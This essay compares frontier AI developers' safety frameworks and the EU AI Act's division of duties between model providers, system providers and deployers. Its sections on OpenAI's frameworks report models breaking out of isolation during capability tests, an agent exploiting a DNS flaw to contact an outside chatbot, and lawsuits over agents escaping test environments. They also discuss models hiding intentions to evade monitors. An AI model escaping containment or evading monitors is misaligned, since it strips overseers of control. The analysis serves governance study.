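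## What developers' safety frameworks require of the model and of the deployment

METR's disagreement with Anthropic was about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Such thresholds are central to most large developers' safety frameworks, the published policies that state when a model becomes dangerous enough to need special protection. The developer first tests what the model can do. If the model crosses a capability threshold, for example because it can help a novice make a known biological weapon, the developer must add safeguards and judge whether they are good enough for the planned deployment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists other shared features, including tests designed not to underestimate a model's abilities and conditions for halting development when safeguards aren't ready.

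The developer therefore ignores safeguards when it tests whether a model crosses the threshold, but counts them in full when it decides whether to release the model. Near the threshold, this can lead to a more capable model causing less harm than a less capable one. Suppose that model X falls just short of the threshold, so its developer releases it without special safeguards, and it causes 300 units of harm a year. Model Y is slightly more capable and would cause 400 units, but it crosses the threshold, so its developer adds safeguards that prevent 95% of the harm. Y then causes 20 units a year, a fifteenth as much as X.

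### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds in each of three areas. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and one at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger.

| Area | High | Critical |
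|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
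| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

To test whether a model reaches these thresholds, OpenAI uses a helpful-only version, which almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the most capable settings and the best available tools. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, it may also retrain the model as an attacker could. It treats the measured capability as a lower bound, since someone may later find a way to make the same model perform better.

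An earlier version of OpenAI's framework relied on rerunning the capability tests with the safeguards on. OpenAI now calls that approach flawed, probably in part because refusals hide what a model can do. It instead writes a Capabilities Report and a separate Safeguards Report, and notes that Anthropic's policy has a similar arrangement.

OpenAI decides whether a model reaches its High threshold in biology by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, an OpenAI model that helps novices make biological weapons still crosses the threshold even if a rival's chatbot already does the same.

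### What "sufficiently minimize" requires

OpenAI can't release a model that reaches High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In the Safeguards Report, OpenAI lists the ways the deployment could lead to severe harm and matches each one to safeguards. It also gives evidence of how well the safeguards work and describes the remaining risk and any important limitations. Its Safety Advisory Group then considers the model's capabilities, the threat, the safeguards and the baseline risk from other companies' models. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited deployment.

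OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no overall number like the threshold T in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High standard as so vague that it would fit any dangerous capability level. That seems right about the overall standard. OpenAI does commit to choosing a measure for each safeguard and a level it must reach, but those levels don't determine the remaining risk, because safeguards can fail on the same requests.

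Competitors can affect this judgment, though not the biology threshold. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first conclude that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other company.

The framework lets OpenAI meet the standard with claims about the model, claims about the deployment, or both. For malicious users, it could argue that the model withstands attempts to obtain dangerous help, that monitoring catches misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, there are five possible claims:

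- The model can't carry out the harm on its own.
- It applies human values reliably in new situations.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm.
- Oversight by people and other AI systems catches harmful actions and prevents them.
- The system gives the model no way to do the harm, because of restricted permissions or isolation.

The first three are about the model and the last two are about its deployment. OpenAI requires only one of the five for each plausible route to harm, so it could approve a misaligned model in a secure sandbox and a well-aligned model with broad permissions under the same standard. The consequences of a failure would differ greatly between the two cases. If the first approval rested only on the sandbox, a configuration error would leave nothing to prevent the harm.

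Under this framework, trained refusals and the removal of dangerous material from the training data both count as safeguards. But the test version has no refusals, so only data filtering can keep a model below the threshold. A company that filters its data well may therefore never need a Safeguards Report.

### The Astra models and the pause in training

A model at the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. It could do severe harm from inside the company if an insider or intruder misuses it, or if it acts against its instructions.

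According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure their full cyber abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and also broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Measuring a dangerous capability often means turning off the protections that would hide it, so a capability test can be one of a model's riskiest deployments. During such a test, safety depends mostly on the model's disposition and on containment.

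OpenAI's response to the break-in soon overlapped with its first Critical finding:

- **August 7:** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.
- **August 18:** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned training run was still on hold.
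- **August 28:** OpenAI restarted the large run it had held back.
- **September 1:** In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber concerns. But the framework was not the only cause, since OpenAI's September account links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. The August 7 finding led OpenAI to monitor all of Astra's tool use, require its strictest security for work with Astra, and keep much of that work paused until it met the new requirements.

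It is also unclear whether OpenAI did everything the framework required. The 2025 version requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. As of August 18, it had not done so, and some Astra training was continuing under tighter controls. OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, though, and it had set new security requirements before it restarted the large run. But outsiders had no published Critical standard to check the September verdict against.

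That verdict relied on changes to both the model and the deployment. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got past the model's refusals fell by about four-fifths. OpenAI also strengthened its classifiers, added a monitor that can stop unauthorized activity, and limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. It gave no comparable figures for these measures in the announcement, so readers can't tell how much each one added.

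OpenAI's capability evidence for Astra came from yet another configuration. The published exploit-development results reflect the access OpenAI gives through Daybreak Blue, a program for people who defend computer systems. Ordinary customers would not get the same performance.

### From research to release

In November, OpenAI explained how its reliance on each safeguard changes as a model moves towards the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarized the stages:

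| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and organizations use it | Alignment, classifiers and investigations afterwards |

During research, OpenAI attributes most of the safety to the deployment, because it doesn't think alignment alone can prevent harm yet and a model in training hasn't finished its safety training. Research can also involve more powerful setups than customers get, such as the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, and training involves huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually.

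Safety depends more on the model's alignment later, when staff let it use the internet and the company's Slack and source code. This is partly because the model has passed more tests by then, and partly because an isolated model couldn't do the work staff want. The greater reliance on alignment at this stage therefore shouldn't be taken as a measure of how well aligned the model is.

An incident on September 20 tested the research safeguards. An agent in training exploited an error in the domain-name lookup system to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reported that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October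 1.

In August, OpenAI had set a rule that staff are expected to pause the activity behind a most-serious alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the September alert was in that category, staff took about five times the 30 minutes allowed. OpenAI has since described a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control would have saved little time in September if the delay was in deciding to give the order.

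OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covered.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI has a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with laws in California and the EU. When OpenAI (2026) introduced it on May 28, the company said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework covers much smaller disasters, including any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. An attack that killed 100 people would count as severe under the new framework but not under the Preparedness Framework.

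In cybersecurity and biology, the top two tiers of the newer framework repeat the High and Critical capability thresholds almost word for word. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model if the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds an acceptable level. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for deployment would no longer hold, which helps show which safeguards an approval depends on.

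OpenAI can't assign its second tier for loss of control from the model alone, because the tier depends partly on whether the model can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. If OpenAI built a better monitor, the same weights could drop below that tier. The tiers for loss of control are mostly exploratory, and OpenAI expects to revise them.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

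Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known kinds of weapon and CB-2 for help with novel ones. This division resembles OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds in biology. Axios noted that Anthropic had previously committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities surpassed what the company could handle.

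A threshold can't determine the amount of harm. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August, the model's abilities stayed the same, but the new configuration needed a separate assessment of the remaining risk.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of the framework in September 2025, and DeepMind published version 3.1 on April 17, 2026. The framework defines a Critical Capability Level as one at which a model or system may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures", but the definition doesn't specify whether a trained refusal is a mitigation.

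When a model reaches a relevant capability level, DeepMind writes a safety case before external launch that analyzes in detail how it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, it also does this before large-scale internal deployments. It applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and version 3.1 added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas to identify less extreme risks sooner. Both measures reduce the problem with model X, which had no special safeguards because it fell just short of a threshold.

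DeepMind separates two lines of defense against a misaligned model. The model-level defense is training the model to behave as intended. The system-level defense is monitoring and access limits, which should prevent harm even if the training has failed. In the expected-harm formula, the model-level defense lowers p, while the system-level defense lowers N or raises b. This division avoids much of the confusion over the word "safeguard", but the two defenses aren't independent, because a model that has learned to hide its intentions could get past both.

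OpenAI and DeepMind treat manipulation differently in their safety frameworks. DeepMind has a Critical Capability Level for models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework. In the newer version of that framework, OpenAI argues that measures around the model, such as monitoring after release, may suit these risks better than tests before release.

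OpenAI's position follows from the same reasoning as Narayanan and Kapoor's, because a persuasive message can look innocent until someone uses it in a campaign. But a monitor covers only the company's own service, so it is no help if the weights are stolen or published. Testing the model first would at least show how much depends on the monitor. DeepMind's definition also treats manipulation as more than a property of the model, since it requires that misuse could reasonably result in additional expected harm on a severe scale, which depends on who uses the model and how many people they reach.

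The three companies' approaches compare as follows:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer tests for | High and Critical capabilities | CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons, among other dangers | Critical and Tracked Capability Levels |
| Trained refusals during capability tests | Almost none | Varies: reduced for influence campaigns, left in for the cyberattack tests of Mythos 5.1 | Unclear from the definition, which excludes "mitigation measures" |
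| Where safeguards get credit | In the Safeguards Report for a deployment, which can include refusals | In separate claims about models and safeguards in its August risk report | In a safety case for a launch or a large internal deployment |
| If a safeguard is withdrawn | A significant change that makes the old reports inapplicable brings a new assessment | A gap in contractors' classifiers led Anthropic to revise its verdict on biological weapons | Flynn and colleagues give no rule, but a safety case that relied on the safeguard would no longer hold |

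OpenAI's rule about significant changes lists letting customers retrain a model, publishing its weights and adding major features. Removing an important classifier would presumably count too. But such a rule works only if the company knows about the change. During the gap in Anthropic's classifiers, a verdict that assumed they were running was wrong.

### One safeguard in several categories

A company can classify the same safeguards differently from one document to the next. In 2025, OpenAI put trained refusals under "robustness" and classifiers that block requests under "usage monitoring". In August 2026, it divided its safeguards into monitoring, alignment and security. By November, it had four groups and listed blocking dangerous requests and actions separately from monitoring. A reader comparing "monitoring" in the 2025 and November 2026 documents could conclude that OpenAI relied on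 it less, when the company had only moved the classifiers to another group.

The Frontier Model Forum avoids part of this problem by classifying tests instead of safeguards. Its maximal capability evaluations correspond roughly to OpenAI's Capabilities Report, and its safeguard evaluations to the Safeguards Report. This classification works well for deciding whether a product is ready for release, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to take the weights elsewhere, because safeguard evaluations test both refusals, which would come with the weights, and classifiers, which would not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more useful to that customer because it separates safeguards built into the model from external ones.

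OpenAI's 2025 robustness category combines safeguards in the model with safeguards in the deployment. It includes trained refusals and methods that alter the model's internal activity while it answers. Someone who copied the weights would get the refusals but would have to rebuild those methods.

### Developers as judges of their own safeguards

Under all three frameworks, the company that wants to release a model also judges whether its safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without the group. A committee of the board can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

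Critics worry that commercial pressure will affect the judgment, and changes within OpenAI have added to the concern. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains. In November, EconoTimes reported that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which, according to the state's attorney general, agents escaped testing environments. The state wants a court to order safeguards, which would leave less of the decision to the company.

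OpenAI has accepted delays to meet its security and safety requirements, so its internal process isn't a formality. It wrote that its new security requirements caused great cost and delay to its research, and EconoTimes reported that it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But the two known pauses in training followed security failures, so they are weak evidence that the company would stop because of a capability test alone.

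Another reply is that outsiders already check some of the work. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published their own reports on the Hugging Face incident, and outside parties test OpenAI's most capable models and their protections against misuse. METR also reviewed parts of Anthropic's August risk report, though Anthropic could veto publication of the review on misaligned models. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI decides when a deployment warrants outside testing. Outside testers can report how often a safeguard fails, but the company decides what failure rate is acceptable.

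OpenAI supports a larger role for governments, including public institutions that test models before release and support for independent assessments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI regards full safety cases as a goal, because it doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. This documentation would let outsiders see which claims are about the model and which are about its containment. They would also need the company to state how much remaining risk it accepts before they could check a verdict of "sufficient".

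## How the EU AI Act divides duties between model providers, system providers and deployers

Under the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, developers are no longer the only judges of their own safeguards. The Act gives separate duties to companies that supply models, companies that supply products built on those models, and organizations that use the products. It therefore has to distinguish a model from the system around it, as an analyst does when deciding how much safety to credit to each.

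### Models, systems and systemic risk

Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products.

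According to Recital 97, part of the explanatory text before the articles, a model is an essential component of a system but becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission treats agents, which typically contain a general-purpose model, as systems because they usually have some kind of interface.

A trained model behind a plain chat window is already an AI system in this sense, even without safeguards such as a classifier or monitor. The definitions leave open whether a classifier that the developer runs on all its traffic belongs to the model or to the system.

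Systemic risk is a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products built on a model. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

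A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. An office that uses an AI assistant to answer its email is a deployer, while someone chatting with the same assistant at home is neither a provider nor a deployer.

### Who has to do what

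| Who | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Since August 2, 2025 |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk (Article 55) | Also test the model, including with simulated attacks; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft | Since August 2, 2025 |
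| Provider of a high-risk system (Article 9) | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| Supplier to a high-risk system, or company that changes one (Article 25) | Share information and technical access, or take over the provider's duties | Same dates as Article 9 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26) | Follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs and report problems | Same dates as Article 9 |

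Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the model duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and, in extreme cases, have a model taken off the market (Soder and Prović, *From Code to Compliance*, 2025).

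The duties for high-risk systems were also due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027, for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the regulation, the delay was due to missing technical standards and to countries that were slow to set up their authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards had appeared by then. The amendments rewrote parts of Article 25 but left Articles 9, 26, 53 and 55 unchanged.

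Most systems are not high-risk. While preparing its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that 85% of systems would face no requirements. Some rules apply to systems outside the high-risk list. Since August 2026, for example, chatbot providers have had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI.

### Reduction by design

Article 9 requires the provider first to eliminate or reduce risks through the system's design and development, as far as technically feasible. The provider must then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The risk that remains must be one the provider judges acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.

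The article refers to the design of the system, which includes much more than the model's weights, so its order is not simply a preference for training over filters. Suppose that a company builds a hiring tool that can rank applicants but has no way to reject them. This permission limit is part of the tool's design, and it prevents automatic rejections whatever the model's disposition. A filter that the company installs later to catch discriminatory comments looks more like an added control. The order is still useful to an analyst, because it discourages a provider from leaving an avoidable flaw in place and relying on a filter to hide it.

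The final judgment under Article 9 is about the deployed system. A provider could meet the requirement with a well-behaved model and few controls, or with a worse-behaved model and stronger controls, provided it had already reduced risks through design as far as was feasible.

### Suppliers and companies that change a system

Under Article 25, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system that someone else built. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) lists the three ways this happens: the company puts its own brand on the system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use.

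The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but keeps some duties. Under the 2026 amendments, it must give the new provider the technical documentation, explain known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service may therefore determine whether the new provider gets the information it needs to estimate p, the chance that the trained model acts harmfully when it can.

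Companies that supply a model, tool or other component for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and access they will give. The European Union exempts suppliers of free, open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

### How the Code of Practice assesses a model

Article 55 doesn't explain how to assess a systemic risk. The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to fill in the details. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces its full text. Independent experts led the drafting, and Zacherl was a vice-chair for the Safety and Security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk.

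A company that follows the chapter goes through these steps before it puts a model on the market:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. The list must include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. It tests the model, works out how each harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity.
3. It compares the results with limits it has already set, leaving a safety margin.
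4. If a risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards or restricts the release, then repeats the assessment.

The second step is essentially an estimate of expected harm, but a company can express it as a word such as "moderate" instead of a number. The third step partly meets the need for developers to say how much remaining risk they accept. As CSET (2025) points out, companies choose their own limits, but having to set them in advance makes it harder to loosen them just before a release.

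Following the Code is a recognized way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can still find that a company's safeguards fall short. CSET also wrote that regulators would presume that a company following the Code complies, but under the 2026 regulation such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

### Filters and staged access count as mitigations of the model

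The safety mitigations listed in the Code include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users. The chapter applies to models, not systems, yet it lets the provider count measures entirely outside the weights. Claude Fable's classifiers and the vetting of Claude Mythos's users would both count as mitigations for the same underlying model.

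This resembles the convention of counting everything a developer ships with a model as part of the model, which could let a good filter conceal how dangerous the model is without it. Two other parts of the chapter make that concealment harder.

The definition of "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. Anthropic therefore couldn't assess only Fable and ignore Mythos or a helpful-only copy. Outside evaluators also get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only one, unless the model is about as safe as one the company has already assessed.

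The other is the Model Report, which the company sends to the AI Office. It must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. For model A in the earlier example, this would probably mean comparing the deployed system's 100 units of harm with the helpful-only model's 9,000. The comparison doesn't require the trained model's 2,000 units, which a customer would need to know if it planned to use its own filters. The AI Office might still work out that figure, because the company also has to report its test results for different versions.

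The public may never see these numbers, because companies only have to publish summaries, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticizes this limit because it reduces outside scrutiny.

### Safety margins for safeguards that fail

A safety margin is the gap a company leaves between its estimate of the risk and the highest risk it will accept. Under the Code, the margin must allow for the chance that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed something, or that people get around the safeguards or turn them off.

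The Code doesn't set the size of the margin. Suppose, for example, that model A's developer accepts at most 300 units of harm a month. With a classifier that stops 95% of harmful acts, A causes 100 units, so the margin is 200. If the classifier stopped only 85%, harm would rise to 10,000 × 0.20 × 0.15 = 300 units and use up the whole margin.

If the developer averages harm over the year, the margin would also cover a complete failure for one month a year, since the average would be (11 × 100 + 2,000) / 12 = 258 units a month. Two such months would raise the average to 417. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers for contractors shows that a long failure is possible, at least for part of a company's traffic.

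Averaging is less suitable for a harm as severe as a biological attack, because a single bad month could be enough for one to happen. A developer could set a limit for each month instead, but then no margin smaller than 1,900 units would cover the loss of A's classifier. In practice, the developer would need a second safeguard that doesn't fail at the same time as the classifier.

The more a company's decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard, including against jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model. The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with EU law, and the framework has a similar provision.

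### How intended use affects the tests

The chapter covers only models, but companies that follow it must also consider the software around the model, the computing power it will have, and how well the safeguards will work in that setting, as far as they can reasonably foresee these. Tests must give the model tools equivalent to those in the products the company plans or is considering, so a company that plans to sell a coding agent can't rely on tests of a chatbot.

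Testers must also match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model. Other sources of risk in the Code include the number of users, the level of human oversight, and the balance between attackers and defenders. This last factor lets a company take account of protection it doesn't provide, such as email scanners that stop phishing.

A material change in how people use the model, or in the products that contain it, can require a new assessment. If the model provider changes the model in a way that requires a new report, it must finish the assessment before the change reaches the market. The provider also generally updates the reports on its most capable models every six months.

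Context has less influence on the limits themselves. Companies have to define risk levels in terms of the model's capabilities, and may also use its dispositions or estimates of harm. A company could therefore follow the Code using thresholds similar to those in the developers' frameworks.

### One refusal, two legal categories

Lawmakers classified safeguards differently when they added a ban on certain sexual images to the Act in 2026. The ban has applied since December 2 and covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent.

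A provider breaks the rule if its system is intended to produce such material. It also breaks the rule if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes. The European Union lists data cleaning, refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and ways to detect abuse as possible safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

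A trained refusal therefore counts as a model mitigation under the Code of Practice and as a system safeguard under this ban. The two classifications don't conflict legally, because in both cases the company has to show that its protection is good enough, whatever the source. But an analyst who added the "model" reduction from one document to the "system" reduction from the other would count the refusal twice.

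The ban also deals with the consent problem that led Narayanan and Kapoor to withdraw one of their exceptions. A company that offers a system for making intimate images should distribute it in a way that lets users collect and prove the depicted person's consent, which the model can't check.

### A second company with weaker filters

Suppose a developer offers a model with systemic risk through its own chat service. A startup uses the same trained model, through the developer's API, to build a chemistry assistant for small laboratories. The API lets customers replace the developer's filters with their own.

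Each product receives 10,000 dangerous chemistry requests a year, and the trained model would answer 10% of them. The developer's filters stop 95% of those answers and the startup's stop 60%:

Developer's service: 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 50 harmful answers

Startup's product: 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 400 harmful answers

The Act and the Code divide the work as follows:

| Step | Who assesses the risk | Who has to reduce it | Who reports |
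|---|---|---|---|
| The developer launches its chat service | The developer | The developer, by training, filters or limits on access | The developer sends its Model Report to the AI Office |
| The developer offers the model to other companies | The developer, for foreseeable products | The developer, in view of how it distributes the model | The developer gives customers information about the model's abilities and limitations |
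| The startup launches the chemistry assistant | The developer, if this materially changes the model's use; the startup has no duty to assess this risk | The developer; the startup only for specific bans | The developer may have to update its Model Report |
| A laboratory uses the assistant to rank job applicants | The laboratory, from December 2027 | The laboratory, with information from its suppliers | The laboratory, as provider of a high-risk system |
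| A user poisons and kills someone with the assistant's help | The developer investigates its model's role | The developer, if the death shows that the risk is unacceptable | The developer, within 10 days of learning that its model was involved |

When the developer launches its chat service, it is the provider of both a model and a system. Under Recital 97, putting one's own model into one's own product counts as placing the model on the market, so the model duties apply even if the developer sells only the finished service.

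Once the developer offers the model to other companies, it can no longer base its assessment on its own filters. A Model Report that included only the 50 harmful answers from the chat service would leave out eight-ninths of the total. The developer could vet customers, require them to keep its filters on, or build enough protection into the weights to make the startup's weak filters matter less. If it follows the Code, it must also answer customers' requests for information about the model, usually within 14 days.

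The startup is the provider of an AI system. Helping chemists is not a listed high-risk use, so the startup doesn't have to assess whether its assistant helps poisoners, even after December 2027. It must still tell people that they are using an AI. If the assistant could also make images, the startup would need adequate safeguards against the kinds that the new ban prohibits.

The laboratory in the fourth row takes on the heaviest duties because it changes the system's purpose to hiring. Hiring is on the high-risk list, so the laboratory becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to follow Article 9. The startup has to help the laboratory unless the startup had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

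If someone dies, the developer must report it within ten days of learning that its model was involved, even indirectly. The deadline would be two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The report must eventually explain the cause, including any safeguards that failed. The startup has no equivalent duty to report, because its product isn't high-risk. The developer has to make it easy for customers to report incidents, but if neither the startup nor anyone else tells it about the death, the ten-day period may never begin.

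### When a modifier becomes a provider

The startup changed the filters but not the weights. A company that retrains a model can become the provider of the modified model, with duties that cover only the modification. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, published in July 2025, limit this to changes that significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses one-third of the computing power used to train the original model.

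By this measure, the startup isn't close to becoming a model provider. Writing a weaker filter takes no training at all.

The threshold works less well for changes that remove safety training. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is 10²⁵. Someone who downloads the weights might remove the refusals with 10²¹ operations, one ten-thousandth of the threshold. That small change could increase harm more than a much larger one that taught the model Portuguese. Under the general principle, it might well count as a significant change in systemic risk, but by the indicative threshold it would not.

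The Code's definition of "model" adds to the doubt. It treats copies with different safeguards as different versions of the same model, so the startup's product could be described as a new version even though the startup isn't a model provider.

In both cases, most of the responsibility stays with the original developer. If it publishes the weights, it should already have considered how easily others could remove the refusals. This arrangement makes sense when the developer knows much more about the model than its customers do. It also means the company choosing the weak filter has no general duty to measure the effect of that choice.

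### What the text leaves open

The developer has to consider products it can reasonably foresee, but it is unclear how weak the developer should assume their filters are. If its interface lets customers go without a filter, that case seems foreseeable, and a cautious developer would count 1,000 harmful answers for the startup instead of 400. A less cautious developer could argue that most customers add some protection.

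It is also unclear whether the developer may count the startup's filters as mitigations. Offering safety tools to other companies is one of the listed mitigations, so a filter that the developer supplies and requires would presumably count. The Code doesn't address a filter that the startup wrote itself. The developer could reasonably include such a filter in an estimate of harm if the developer had measured its performance and would learn of any change. Otherwise, the developer would be relying on the startup's unverified claim of 60%.

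These questions are harder to settle because no single regulator automatically sees both the 50 harmful answers and the 400. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and, with some exceptions, systems whose provider belongs to the same company group as the model's provider, so it can examine the developer's model and chat service together. National authorities supervise most systems built on another company's model, including the startup's. They gained their powers in August 2026, but in practice enforcement can begin only in countries that have set up these authorities, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

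The AI Office may also lack the staff to pursue such details. Soder and Prović doubted in 2025 whether it could build enough technical expertise to use its powers. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

### Do model duties ignore context?

Critics who regard safety as a property of a deployment could object that the Act regulates a model before anyone knows what it will be used for. This criticism fits the presumption based on computing power well, because the threshold of 10²⁵ operations is the same whether a model answers questions about train tickets or pathogens. Soder and Prović counted about 33 models above that threshold in July 2025.

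The duties that follow classification depend much more on context. Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's use as well as from its development, and the Commission can consider a model's autonomy and access to tools when deciding whether to classify it as having systemic risk. Companies that follow the Code must test the model in the settings they expect and reassess it when those settings change. The objection therefore applies more to how the Act selects models than to how companies must assess them.

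The remaining weakness is that the developer predicts the context of use. It may know little about what its customers do, and it has a commercial reason to expect responsible use.

### Do system duties leave gaps?

The opposite worry is that rules for systems miss general-purpose products. The high-risk list is organized by purpose, so it covers a tool for ranking job applicants but not an assistant that will discuss almost anything, even though someone could ask that assistant for help making a poison.

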